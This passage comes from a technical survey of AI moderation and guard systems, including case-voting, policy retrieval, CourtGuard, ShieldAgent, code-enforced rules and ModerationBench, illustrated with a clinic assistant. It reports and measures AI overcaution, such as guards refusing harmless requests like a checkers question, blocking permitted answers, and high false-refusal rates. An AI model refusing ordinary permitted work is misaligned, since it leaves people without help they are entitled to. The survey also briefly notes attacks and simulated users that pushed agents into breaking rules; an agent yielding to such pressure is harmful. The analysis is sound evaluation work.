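Some courts can overrule an earlier decision they consider wrong. Relabelling a case is similar, but changes only one vote. If 15 neighbouring cases keep the old label, they will outvote the corrected one, whereas a single high court ruling can displace many earlier decisions. However, one bad case does less damage in a vote when its neighbours are sound, while a lower court may have to follow a bad precedent until a higher court overrules it.

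Content moderation can use precedents that come with reasons. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) makes its earlier decisions "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar. Each decision must include a plain-language explanation. This is practical for a board that chooses its cases, but much harder for a system that has to check every post.

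Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested something in between. Their system retrieves 15 past cases, and a person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The precedents determine the verdict. In four of five groups, this was more accurate than applying written rules, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points when a language model marked the cases and by 16.0 to 23.3 points when people did. When people saw the cases but could decide freely, they did not do significantly better than with rules in those four groups. This supports CaseLaw's principle that past cases should settle the verdict, although here a person or model had first removed the cases that didn't apply. The human experiment was small, and the result for one Reddit community rests on a single batch of ten comments.

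### A request with one decisive fact

The missing step matters most when a request resembles permitted cases in every respect but one. Suppose the clinic's library contains many questions about sleep and blood pressure, all labelled "allow". A patient writes, "I sleep badly and my blood pressure is high. What should I change in the evening? I also have chest pain right now." The last sentence makes this a possible emergency, so the clinic wants a human to take over.

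The library might contain one earlier request that mentions chest pain, labelled "send to a human", and the search might rank it first. But if 13 ordinary sleep questions also reach their thresholds, the vote is 13 to 1 for "allow". A nurse would disregard those 13 cases because none of the patients was in pain. The clinic could add more chest-pain cases, but it would need enough of them to win the vote on every wellness topic. It could also raise the thresholds of the permitted cases, but that would send more ordinary questions to staff.

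Higher thresholds help only if the decisive fact lowers the similarity, which it may not. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. In controlled comparisons in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), reversing a statement usually moved the embedding more than rewording it did, so the paper cautions against concluding that embeddings can't represent negation. But people tend to reverse a statement by changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement may share almost no words with the original, so a threshold can admit the reversal and exclude the restatement.

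NoteCap may reduce this problem by copying the decisive passage into its fields. The paired CoPro prompts of Liu and colleagues provide a partial test. CaseLaw's precision and recall on safe prompts imply that it labelled only about 150 of the 4,000 harmful prompts as safe. This is encouraging, but the decisive element in CoPro is always the harmful concept, which is the kind of content NoteCap is meant to extract. An extractor trained on social media posts might omit a patient's remark about chest pain, and relabelling could not then make the vote depend on that remark.

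### What can distort the vote

Every qualifying case has one vote, so a label can win just because the library contains more cases of it. Lu and colleagues varied the balance of labels while keeping the library at 40,000 cases. With equal numbers of each label, the average F1 was 83.8%. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall on the worst-recognised label dropped from 76.6% to 51.4%. This matters in practice because CaseLaw is meant to grow by adding cases from its own moderation logs. On most platforms those logs would consist mainly of safe posts, so adding them without sampling would make CaseLaw worse at recognising harmful ones.

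Near-duplicates cause a similar problem by giving one situation many votes. When three quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, F1 fell to 69.5%, lower than the 72.3% that CaseLaw achieved with a library of just 5,000 cases. If moderators mislabel a widely copied post, its copies can repeat the error in the same vote. A clinic that stores every version of a common question would do better to keep a few varied examples.

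Lu and colleagues call the method "training-free", but this is true only of adapting to a policy change. They first trained the extractor, NoteCap, on 100,000 posts annotated with the structured fields, twice as many as in the benchmark. The extractor is essential, since voting on embeddings of the raw posts was far less accurate. Xiaohongshu can spread that work over many policies, but a small clinic would have to find a suitable extractor or annotate its own data.

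The researchers built both the system and its main benchmark. The 40,000 library cases came from the same collection as the test posts, and the same moderators labelled both, which favours a method that relies on close matches. The CoPro and Reddit results help address this, but the same team ran those tests.

The nearest outside evidence suggests that the value of past decisions varies. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave two models a community's full rules, with and without the five most similar past decisions. The models judged each case themselves rather than by a vote of those decisions. In six large Reddit communities, adding the past decisions raised one model's accuracy by 12.35 percentage points and lowered the other's by 1.4.

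A vote also can't choose a label that none of the retrieved cases has, and their data show that the relevant label is often missing. In a test across a wider set of communities, the five retrieved decisions included an example of the rule at issue for 51.6% of civility cases, but for only 8.0% of cases under location-based rules. CaseLaw avoided this problem on MFO-RedNotes because it had four labels and thousands of examples of each, but a platform with hundreds of rarely broken rules may have no past case to retrieve.

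## Retrieving written rules

Even when no past case fits a request, a system can retrieve the relevant clauses from the platform's written rules. It can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it, before anyone has broken it. However, the judge must decide how the rule's general wording applies to a particular request, without the example a past case would provide.

### From a document to searchable clauses

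A single embedding of a ten-page policy would capture its general subject but lose its individual clauses, so software first cuts the document into chunks. In CourtGuard, Suleymanov and colleagues use chunks of 1,024 characters (about 170 words) and repeat the last 256 characters of each chunk at the start of the next. With fixed cuts of this size, the overlap ensures that any passage of up to 256 characters (about 40 words) appears whole in at least one chunk, though a longer passage may not.

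To check a response, CourtGuard embeds it together with the user's prompt and retrieves the three nearest chunks of the policy document. The judge therefore receives about 500 words, however long the document is.

CourtGuard's main policy is the AILuminate standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The researchers condensed the standard from 53 pages to five before indexing it, to keep the retrieved text relevant. Assuming 3,000 characters a page, this cut the number of chunks from about 200 to about 20. Condensing the standard did much of the selecting that retrieval is supposed to do, so CourtGuard's results are weak evidence of how well retrieval works on a long policy.

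### A rule in one chunk and its exception in another

Suppose page 2 of a clinic's policy forbids the assistant to name the cause of a patient's symptoms. Page 6, in a section on medical records, adds an exception: the assistant may explain a diagnosis that one of the clinic's doctors has already recorded. A patient writes, "Your doctor put type 2 diabetes in my file. Is that why I'm always thirsty?" The assistant says yes and explains why. The system then searches the policy and ranks its clauses as follows (the similarity scores are invented for this example).

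| Rank | Clause | Similarity | Reaches the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not name the cause of a patient's symptoms (page 2) | 0.78 | yes |
| 2 | General information about diabetes is allowed (page 3) | 0.74 | yes |
| 3 | Refer patients with new symptoms to a nurse (page 2) | 0.71 | yes |
| 4 | A diagnosis already on file may be explained (page 6) | 0.66 | no |

The judge receives the prohibition without the exception and blocks a permitted answer. Overlapping the chunks can't help, because the two clauses are four pages apart. The judge may also permit too much if the policy limits the exception to diagnoses from the past year and that limit is in another chunk.

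Exceptions like this are common in real policies. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces expert-written advertising rules in which many prohibitions have sub-rules. One rule bans pictures of visible injuries, but its sub-rule permits bandages and casts. If the text were split between the two and only the ban were retrieved, an advertisement for bandages would be treated as a violation.

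The easiest remedy is to write each exception into the same entry as its rule and to split the document between rules instead of at a fixed length. An operator can also retrieve more clauses, which makes the prompt more likely to include the exception but lengthens every prompt.

### How CourtGuard reaches a verdict

CourtGuard gives the retrieved clauses to two agents, which can be the same language model with different instructions. The attacker argues that the response breaks the policy and could lead to real harm. In reply, the defender cites evidence of compliance, exemptions such as research or education, and the skills and equipment that a wrongdoer would still need. After two rounds, a judge reads the whole exchange and the clauses, then gives two scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

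The regulatory score measures how clearly the response breaks the policy. The practical score measures how much the response would help someone cause harm. The judge is instructed to give a practical score of 1 if the response saves a wrongdoer less than 30% of the effort and 3 if it saves more than 60%. A fixed rule turns the total into a verdict.

| | Practical threat 1 | Practical threat 2 | Practical threat 3 |
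|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulatory threat 1** | 2, safe | 3, safe | 4, borderline |
| **Regulatory threat 2** | 3, safe | 4, borderline | 5, unsafe |
| **Regulatory threat 3** | 4, borderline | 5, unsafe | 6, unsafe |

A clear breach with a low practical threat scores 3 + 1, so it is rated borderline at most. Most breaches of the clinic's policy would be of this kind. For example, giving a worried patient a diagnosis clearly violates the policy but doesn't save a wrongdoer any effort. A partial breach, such as a strong hint at the cause, might score 2 + 1 and pass as safe. Adding the scores works well for policies against weapons or fraud, because those breaches matter mainly for the harm they enable. A clinic that wants its rules enforced as written should use the regulatory score alone, or at least send every borderline case to a human.

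The procedure is also slow. Each check requires four arguments and a judgment of at least 300 words, whereas Llama Guard outputs only a few words. To save time, CourtGuard skips the debate and returns "safe" when a response contains a stock refusal phrase. It would also return "safe" for a response that declines to give a diagnosis and then gives one.

### CourtGuard's benchmark results

Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on 1,785 items from eight datasets. In each test, all the agents used the same model, either GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) or Llama-3-70B. The averages below weight each dataset equally.

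| System | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one simple prompt | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Vote among Llama-3-70B agents, no policy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 0.87 | 0.86 |

CourtGuard has the highest averages, but it leads WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI that doesn't use retrieval, by only one point in accuracy and two in F1. When all 1,785 items are weighted equally, CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B loses its lead over the voting agents, with 1,527 correct judgements to their 1,529. These benchmarks mostly cover harms that a capable model already recognises, such as violence and cybercrime, so a written policy adds little.

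The choice of model affects false refusals more than the averages indicate. With GPT-OSS-20B, CourtGuard caught 86.2% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 15.0% of safe ones. With Llama-3-70B and a single round of debate, it caught 71.8% and wrongly flagged 5.4%. On the clinic's 10,000 requests, the GPT-OSS-20B version would catch 233 violations and raise about 1,460 false alarms, a precision of 14%. The Llama-3-70B version would catch 194 and raise about 520, a precision of 27%. Both might raise fewer false alarms in practice, because the clinic's harmless answers may be easier to recognise than those in the benchmarks.

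Some of CourtGuard's apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark labels. In one example, a chatbot explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the dataset labelled the answer safe. CourtGuard flagged it under a clause against presenting false information as fact. The researchers suggest using the system to audit datasets. This may suit it better than live filtering because the delay caused by its debates matters less in an audit.

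### No policy, one policy and two policies

To find out what the retrieved text contributes, the researchers ran CourtGuard with an empty store, with the MLCommons document alone, and with both that document and OpenAI's usage policies. The table shows accuracy after two rounds on three of the datasets.

| Model and store | JailJudge (300 items) | WildGuard test set (445) | HarmBench (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
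| GPT-OSS-20B, no policy | 81.7% | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one policy | 84.0% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, two policies | 88.7% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, no policy | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, one policy | 82.3% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, two policies | 87.0% | 87.9% | 85.7% |

Giving the judge one policy did not reliably improve its accuracy. With Llama-3-70B, it judged three fewer items correctly on JailJudge and eight fewer on the WildGuard set, but one more on HarmBench. These differences could be chance, but they show no sign of a benefit. The comparison is also uneven because the judge without a policy used only the practical score, so both the store and the scoring rule differed.

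Going from one policy to two is a cleaner test because nothing else changed. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that performance is limited by how much the stored policies cover. That is reasonable for benchmarks of general harm, whose labels don't follow any single organisation's rules, but a clinic that added OpenAI's policies to its store would be enforcing rules it had never adopted.

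### Swapping in a new policy

To test whether an operator can change the policy without retraining, the researchers replaced the MLCommons document with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism. They then ran CourtGuard on 100 past edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model trained to follow supplied policies. The base model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 86%.

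With 100 edits, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%. CourtGuard judged only four more edits correctly than the base model did. Even if the two systems differed on only those four edits, two equally good systems would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The test shows that CourtGuard works tolerably on a new task, but it does not show that CourtGuard beats the base model or equals the dedicated one.

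The base model's 86% also suggests that the task was not very new to the model. Wikipedia's rules have been public for years and were probably in its training data. One verdict printed in the paper cites Wikipedia's policies on reliable sources and neutrality, although the researchers had loaded only the vandalism policy. That policy may mention the other two, or the model may have recalled them from training. A better test would use rules invented for the purpose, which a model could get only from the knowledge base.

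A second test used 33 difficult cases on privacy and copyright. The store held two articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the EU's 2001 copyright directive. A legal expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts and agreed with 31 of the 33 (93.9%), though the true rate of agreement could be from about 80% to 98%. The expert read the system's argument before deciding whether to agree, and may have been persuaded by its fluency. Asking the expert to decide each case first would have given a more independent measure. The test also can't show how much the retrieved articles helped, because it has no score for the same model working from memory.

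### Letting the model decide when to look

CourtGuard retrieves clauses for every response. Constant retrieval can cause false refusals, because a judge that always receives prohibitions tends to find one that fits. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when the prompt always contained retrieved rules, the Qwen3 models matched harmless requests to prohibited categories and refused them.

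The Adaptive Safe Context Learning method gives the answering model a lookup tool and lets the model decide when to use it. The tool searches 107 rules in 21 categories. Each rule is a separate entry, so no rule gets split. If a request seems sensitive, the model calls the tool and reads the rules it returns before deciding whether to answer.

Without training, the tool increased false refusals. Across the three model sizes, models with the tool refused 23% to 28% of harmless requests, compared with 5% to 6% for the same models without any safety instruction. They retrieved the rules but were poor at judging whether the rules applied. Training lowered the false refusal rate to between 4% and 6% and raised the share of harmful requests handled safely to about 99%.

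The models were first trained to imitate about 3,500 worked examples, some with a lookup and some without. They were then trained on further requests, with rewards for refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones. They received no reward if they presented an invented rule as a retrieved one, which the untrained models sometimes did.

Rewards of this kind push a model towards calling the lookup tool every time, because the more common behaviour is reinforced more often. The researchers tried slightly penalising each lookup on harmless requests, but within 50 training steps the model had stopped looking up rules for them. They therefore gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer among several answers to the same request. This kept the lookup rate about ten percent below the rate under ordinary training and preserved more of the model's general reasoning ability. It did not reduce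 false refusals, which on the smallest model were 6.0% with the new weighting and 4.4% without it.

Most of the improvement in false refusals comes from one test, OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers drew their harmless training examples from the same collection as this test, so the last column below leaves it out.

| Qwen3-8B | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless refused, all five tests | Harmless refused, without OR-Bench-Hard |
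|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Lookup tool, untrained | 96.6% | 22.7% | 10.5% |
| Lookup tool, trained | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

On the other four tests, training still cut false refusals by more than half, but they remained more common than in the model with no safety instruction. The 30-point gain in safety justifies those extra refusals. These results should be read with some caution because the same guard model, Qwen3-Guard, provided the training reward and scored the models afterwards.

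For example, a model trained on reasoning about safety rules refused to answer "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" after connecting the question with a rule on harassment. The model trained with the lookup tool considered the rules, identified the question as one about a board game, and gave strategy advice.

A clinic could use this method to avoid needless checks on ordinary questions about sleep. As with AgentGuard, though, the lookup is only advisory, and the model won't retrieve the relevant rule if it doesn't classify a patient's question as sensitive.

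### Retrieving rules by action

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks an agent's proposed actions, such as sending a record or cancelling a booking. An action is more definite than the wording of a request, so the system can look up the type of action instead of matching text. It then retrieves every rule linked to that type.

In preparation, GPT-4o reads the regulations and company handbooks and extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source. It then turns the policies into logical rules made of true-or-false statements. For the clinic, one rule might be "if the assistant sends a record, then the patient has consented". Further passes split compound rules, replace vague statements with ones that software can observe, and merge duplicates. Finally, the system groups the rules by action, so an exception on page 6 would end up beside its rule on page 2 if both concern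 sending records.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the group for that action and uses tools to find out which statements are true, for example by searching the agent's history for the patient's consent. Each rule has a weight *θ*, which the system learns from labelled examples. The probability of a situation grows with the weights of the rules it obeys:

P(situation) = exp(sum of *θ* for the rules obeyed) / *Z*

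where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system compares the situation in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ *ε*

Suppose the consent rule is the only rule, it has a weight of 2, and the patient has not consented. Acting breaks the rule and gives exp(0) = 1, while not acting obeys it and gives exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76, so with a threshold *ε* of 0 the system blocks the action. If the patient has consented, acting and not acting both obey the rule, so the difference is 0 and the action goes ahead.

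The researchers tested ShieldAgent on their own benchmark of web agents, where they had used attacks to make the agents break specific rules. Under two kinds of attack, ShieldAgent judged 90.4% and 91.7% of the records correctly and wrongly flagged 5.6% and 4.0% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, given the complete policy in one prompt, judged 73.3% and 75.8% of the records correctly and named only 31.5% of the violated rules, compared with about 90% for ShieldAgent.

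Asking GPT-4o about each rule separately raised accuracy to about 82% but produced false alarms on 15% to 18% of safe records. This method flags a record as soon as one rule appears broken, so a 1% false alarm rate per rule would wrongly flag 18% of safe records over 20 rules. Retrieving only the rules for the current action leaves fewer chances for such errors, which is probably part of ShieldAgent's advantage.

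The benchmark suits ShieldAgent, because each attack was designed to violate at least one rule that the researchers had already extracted from the policies. Results were weaker when ShieldAgent supervised a working agent. On tasks in GitLab, a platform for software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a rule. Each check in the main benchmark also took more than 30 seconds.

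### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

ShieldAgent's logic is exact, but a language model supplies much of its input. If the model wrongly concludes that a patient has consented, the system will correctly apply the rule to false information. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and argue that ordinary program code should enforce many such rules. For example, a booking tool can compare the user's identity with the name on a ticket and reject the request if they differ, without a model having to retrieve or interpret the rule.

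The study covered the rules for three agents, which handle airline bookings, a car's controls and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. All but five of those needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm. The share was lowest for the medical records agent, at 34 of 57 rules, or 60%. A language model had written most of that agent's policy for the study.

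The researchers then ran the agents with the full policy in the prompt, with and without the checks in code.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

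With the checks, no run could break the rules they covered. The agents also completed more tasks, perhaps because a blocked action returned an error message describing what to correct. The airline gains could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but nothing suggests that the checks made the agents less useful. Without checks, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of the runs in which simulated users tried to make it do so.

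Code can't enforce rules about what an assistant says. Hong and colleagues give the example of a requirement to avoid offering medical judgment, which is the clinic's central rule. Other rules could be enforced by code but need knowledge that programmers lack. The team left out ten such medical rules, including rules on the right units for different drugs, because it had no medical expert. The clinic should therefore divide its policy between code, which can ensure that the assistant sends a record only to its owner, and retrieved clauses, which can help a judge decide whether an answer amounts to a diagnosis. ShieldAgent's extraction step could still be useful for the rules that code can enforce, since programmers need a precise list of rules before writing the checks.

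Lists of specific written rules are rare. Hong and colleagues found that 61% of 80 agent safety benchmarks state no rules, and another 24% state only general goals, such as refusing anything unsafe.

### Drafting a policy from web searches

A clinic without a written policy might ask a model to draft one. Wu, Liu and colleagues built Deep Policy Research to do this from a one-sentence definition of the forbidden content. A language model writes search queries, extracts rules from the pages it finds, removes weak or repeated ones, and sorts the rest into sections. It then looks for gaps in the draft and searches again, for three rounds in total.

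The researchers tested the drafts by putting the whole policy into a small model's prompt, so the results measure the quality of the rules without any retrieval. On five categories from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, using the drafted policy instead of only the definition raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. Using six randomly chosen examples instead of a policy lowered F1 for both models.

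A comparison with expert rules is more useful. The researchers took a human-written policy from Taboola, an advertising company, and replaced one section at a time.

| Section | One-sentence definition | Drafted from the web | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Exploitative images | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive content | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |
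| Financial claims | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |

The drafts nearly matched the experts on exploitative images and misrepresentation but closed little of the gap on financial claims. Wu and colleagues attribute this to company-specific wording and disclaimers that public web pages don't contain. A clinic's policy is likely to have the same problem, because web searches can find general advice on health chatbots but not what this clinic's doctors have agreed to supervise.

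Some of the drafted rules also misuse their sources. One describes a pattern of pronouns as a feature of sexual content, although its source is a newspaper report on how sex offenders write. Another classifies hiding an injury as self-harm, but its source is a press release about a chatbot that told a child how to hide a bruise from child protection officers. A third associates harmless idioms such as "bite the bullet" with violence, so a judge applying it would refuse ordinary speech. Each rule comes with the passage it was based on, so a reviewer can catch these errors. The system is better suited to drafting rules for an expert to review than to adding them to a store unattended.

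### How well guard models handle rules from different fields

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 guard models and services had already learned the rules of each field in training, which would make retrieving them unnecessary. Its dataset (unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard-8B in *TRACE*) draws more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policies in eight fields. For each rule, a language model wrote examples that break it, then rewrote them as harmless examples on the same topic. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the systems.

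| System | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Education | Code | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 6.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o as a guard | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 74.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 78.2 |

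About half of the examples are harmless, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 67. Llama Guard 4 scores below that in every column, and no system in the table reaches it for code. Granite Guardian 3B, a small model from IBM, does well in finance, law and education, which shows that training can cover specialised fields when a developer includes them.

Llama Guard has improved unevenly across versions. Its average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score on hate speech fell slightly, from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

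The systems' usual error is missing violations. On social media, the 19 systems averaged 0.701 for precision but only 0.479 for recall. Kang and colleagues didn't test a system that retrieves the relevant rule, so their results show the gap but not whether a store of rules would close it. The eight fields they tested don't include medicine, so the clinic would have to test a guard model on its own questions before deciding whether to build a store.

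## Rules, examples or the whole policy in the prompt

A clinic with a ten-page policy may not need to search it. If the judge reads the whole policy with every request, it always sees both a rule on page 2 and the exception to that rule on page 6. Whether retrieval is still worth building depends on how well models follow a long policy and how much the extra reading costs.

### How long real policies are

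*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts the words in four platforms' policies, separating definitions of forbidden content from the reasons for the rules and the details of enforcement.

| Part of the policy | Bluesky | X | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | 3,014 | 9,412 | 10,643 | 26,298 |
| Definitions | 242 | 423 | 2,810 | 1,854 |
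| Reasons | 1,574 | 2,668 | 1,993 | 3,156 |
| Details | 1,198 | 6,321 | 5,840 | 21,288 |

At about four tokens for every three words, Bluesky's policy is 4,000 tokens long and Meta's is 35,000. Many current models accept prompts of either length, but they may not apply all of the text correctly. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) called putting the whole policy in the prompt the simplest way to moderate with a language model, but warned that models tended to "lose the plot" in longer instructions and were too slow and expensive for live moderation.

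### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI has since released an open model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and then labels the content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its design follows Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that the company trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments.

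OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model applies several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if every label is right. The 120-billion-parameter version succeeded on 46.3% of items and the 20-billion version on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Because one wrong label fails the whole item, the error rate per policy can be much lower than the failure rate per item. With ten policies, for example, a model that got each label right 92.6% of the time would get all ten right 46% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the actual error rate per policy is unknown. The 120-billion and 20-billion versions both had an F1 of about 83% on one public dataset and 79–80% on another.

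OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than the model, and that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner review it.

Policy length is a further constraint. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens but says 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, works best. The guide bases this range on early testing and gives no accuracy figures for different lengths. Only Bluesky's policy is under 10,000 tokens, and all four are far above 600. The guide suggests compressing long policies, but Wu and colleagues found with advertising rules that summarising a policy could make the judge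 less accurate.

### Giving the judge less to read

*SafePyramid* partly tests the effect of narrowing the policy. It first gave models a whole policy and asked which rules a conversation broke, then asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised. The scores below show how often a model found the right set of violated rules, exactly or nearly.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Same structure, invented concepts | Average |
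|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |

Narrowing the policy more than doubled gpt-oss-safeguard's average score but barely changed GPT-5.5's. The smaller model's score fell sharply when rules began to modify one another. Length alone doesn't explain its difficulty, because even the longest policy and conversation together came to fewer than 6,000 tokens.

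This still doesn't test retrieval, because the researchers checked every rule and supplied the context it needed, whereas a search can miss a rule or its context. Wu and colleagues' results suggest how much a miss might reduce performance. When they removed the section on financial claims from an advertising policy, F1 on those claims fell from 0.833 to 0.500.

A search can also return the right clause without the context needed to understand it. *CLASH* (2026), which looks for contradictions between policies, gives the example "The supervisor shall approve all requests". On its own, this could refer to leave, overtime or purchasing. *CLASH* has a language model add a sentence to each clause saying what the clause does and to whom it applies, based on a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. The clinic could do the same before indexing its policy.

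### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues compared written rules with examples on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts released in September 2026. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled most of the disagreements. None of the labels came from professional moderators.

| Group of 1,000 posts | How the researchers chose them | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From all posts on the platform | 2.7% |
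| Moderated | From posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% |

In the first set of tests, models received the definitions of Bluesky's labels, either alone or with the reasons, the details or both. The details helped most, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. However, the "whole policy" is partly a reconstruction, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. The researchers had a language model write many of the details from the documentation of Hive, the image classifier Bluesky uses, and took others from a Bluesky report.

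In the second set, models received only the definitions and past posts, with ten examples for each label and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the examples in three ways:

- **Random:** any ten posts with that label.
- **Prototypical:** the ten posts closest to the average embedding for that label.
- **Contextual:** the ten posts with that label most similar to the one under review. This is top-k retrieval, carried out separately for each label.

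Prototypical examples gave the best results for most models. The table compares their results on random posts with those from using the whole policy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Whole policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prototypical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Whole policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
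| Gemma 4 | Prototypical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Whole policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Prototypical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The random group is too small to separate 0.60 from 0.59. At a rate of 2.7%, it contains about 27 unsafe posts, though the published recall figures fit a count of 24. If there were 24, Gemini caught 16 of them with either the policy or examples, and the only difference was that it wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts with the policy and 14 with examples. With so few unsafe posts, a recall of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.47 to 0.82.

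The near-moderated group gives a better comparison because it has about 346 unsafe posts. In that group, Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.79 and 0.76. For these models, the policy and examples seem to give about the same accuracy, though some weaker models did worse with examples.

The lead over Bluesky's system is more certain, because that system caught only about 3 of the 24 unsafe posts. Bluesky's system also raised no false alarms, which may suit a platform that wants to avoid removing harmless posts. If the clinic's filter matched Gemini's rates with the whole policy in the prompt, it would catch about 180 of the clinic's 270 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 130 harmless ones.

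### Why the nearest examples did worst

Averaged across ten models, the false refusal rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with the nearest examples. At 28.7%, the clinic would refuse about 2,800 harmless requests. The most common mistake was labelling a harmless post as rude, which happened 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with the nearest ones.

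The test's design probably contributed. Every post came with ten similar posts for each unsafe label, whether or not any label applied. The safe examples came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies, so a casual joke might resemble the rude examples more than the safe ones. Some examples were also misleading, since the annotators judged 16% of the posts in the moderated group harmless. The result is evidence against giving nearest neighbours to an untrained judge, but it is weaker evidence about Class-RAG, which balances safe and unsafe examples and trains the judge to use them.

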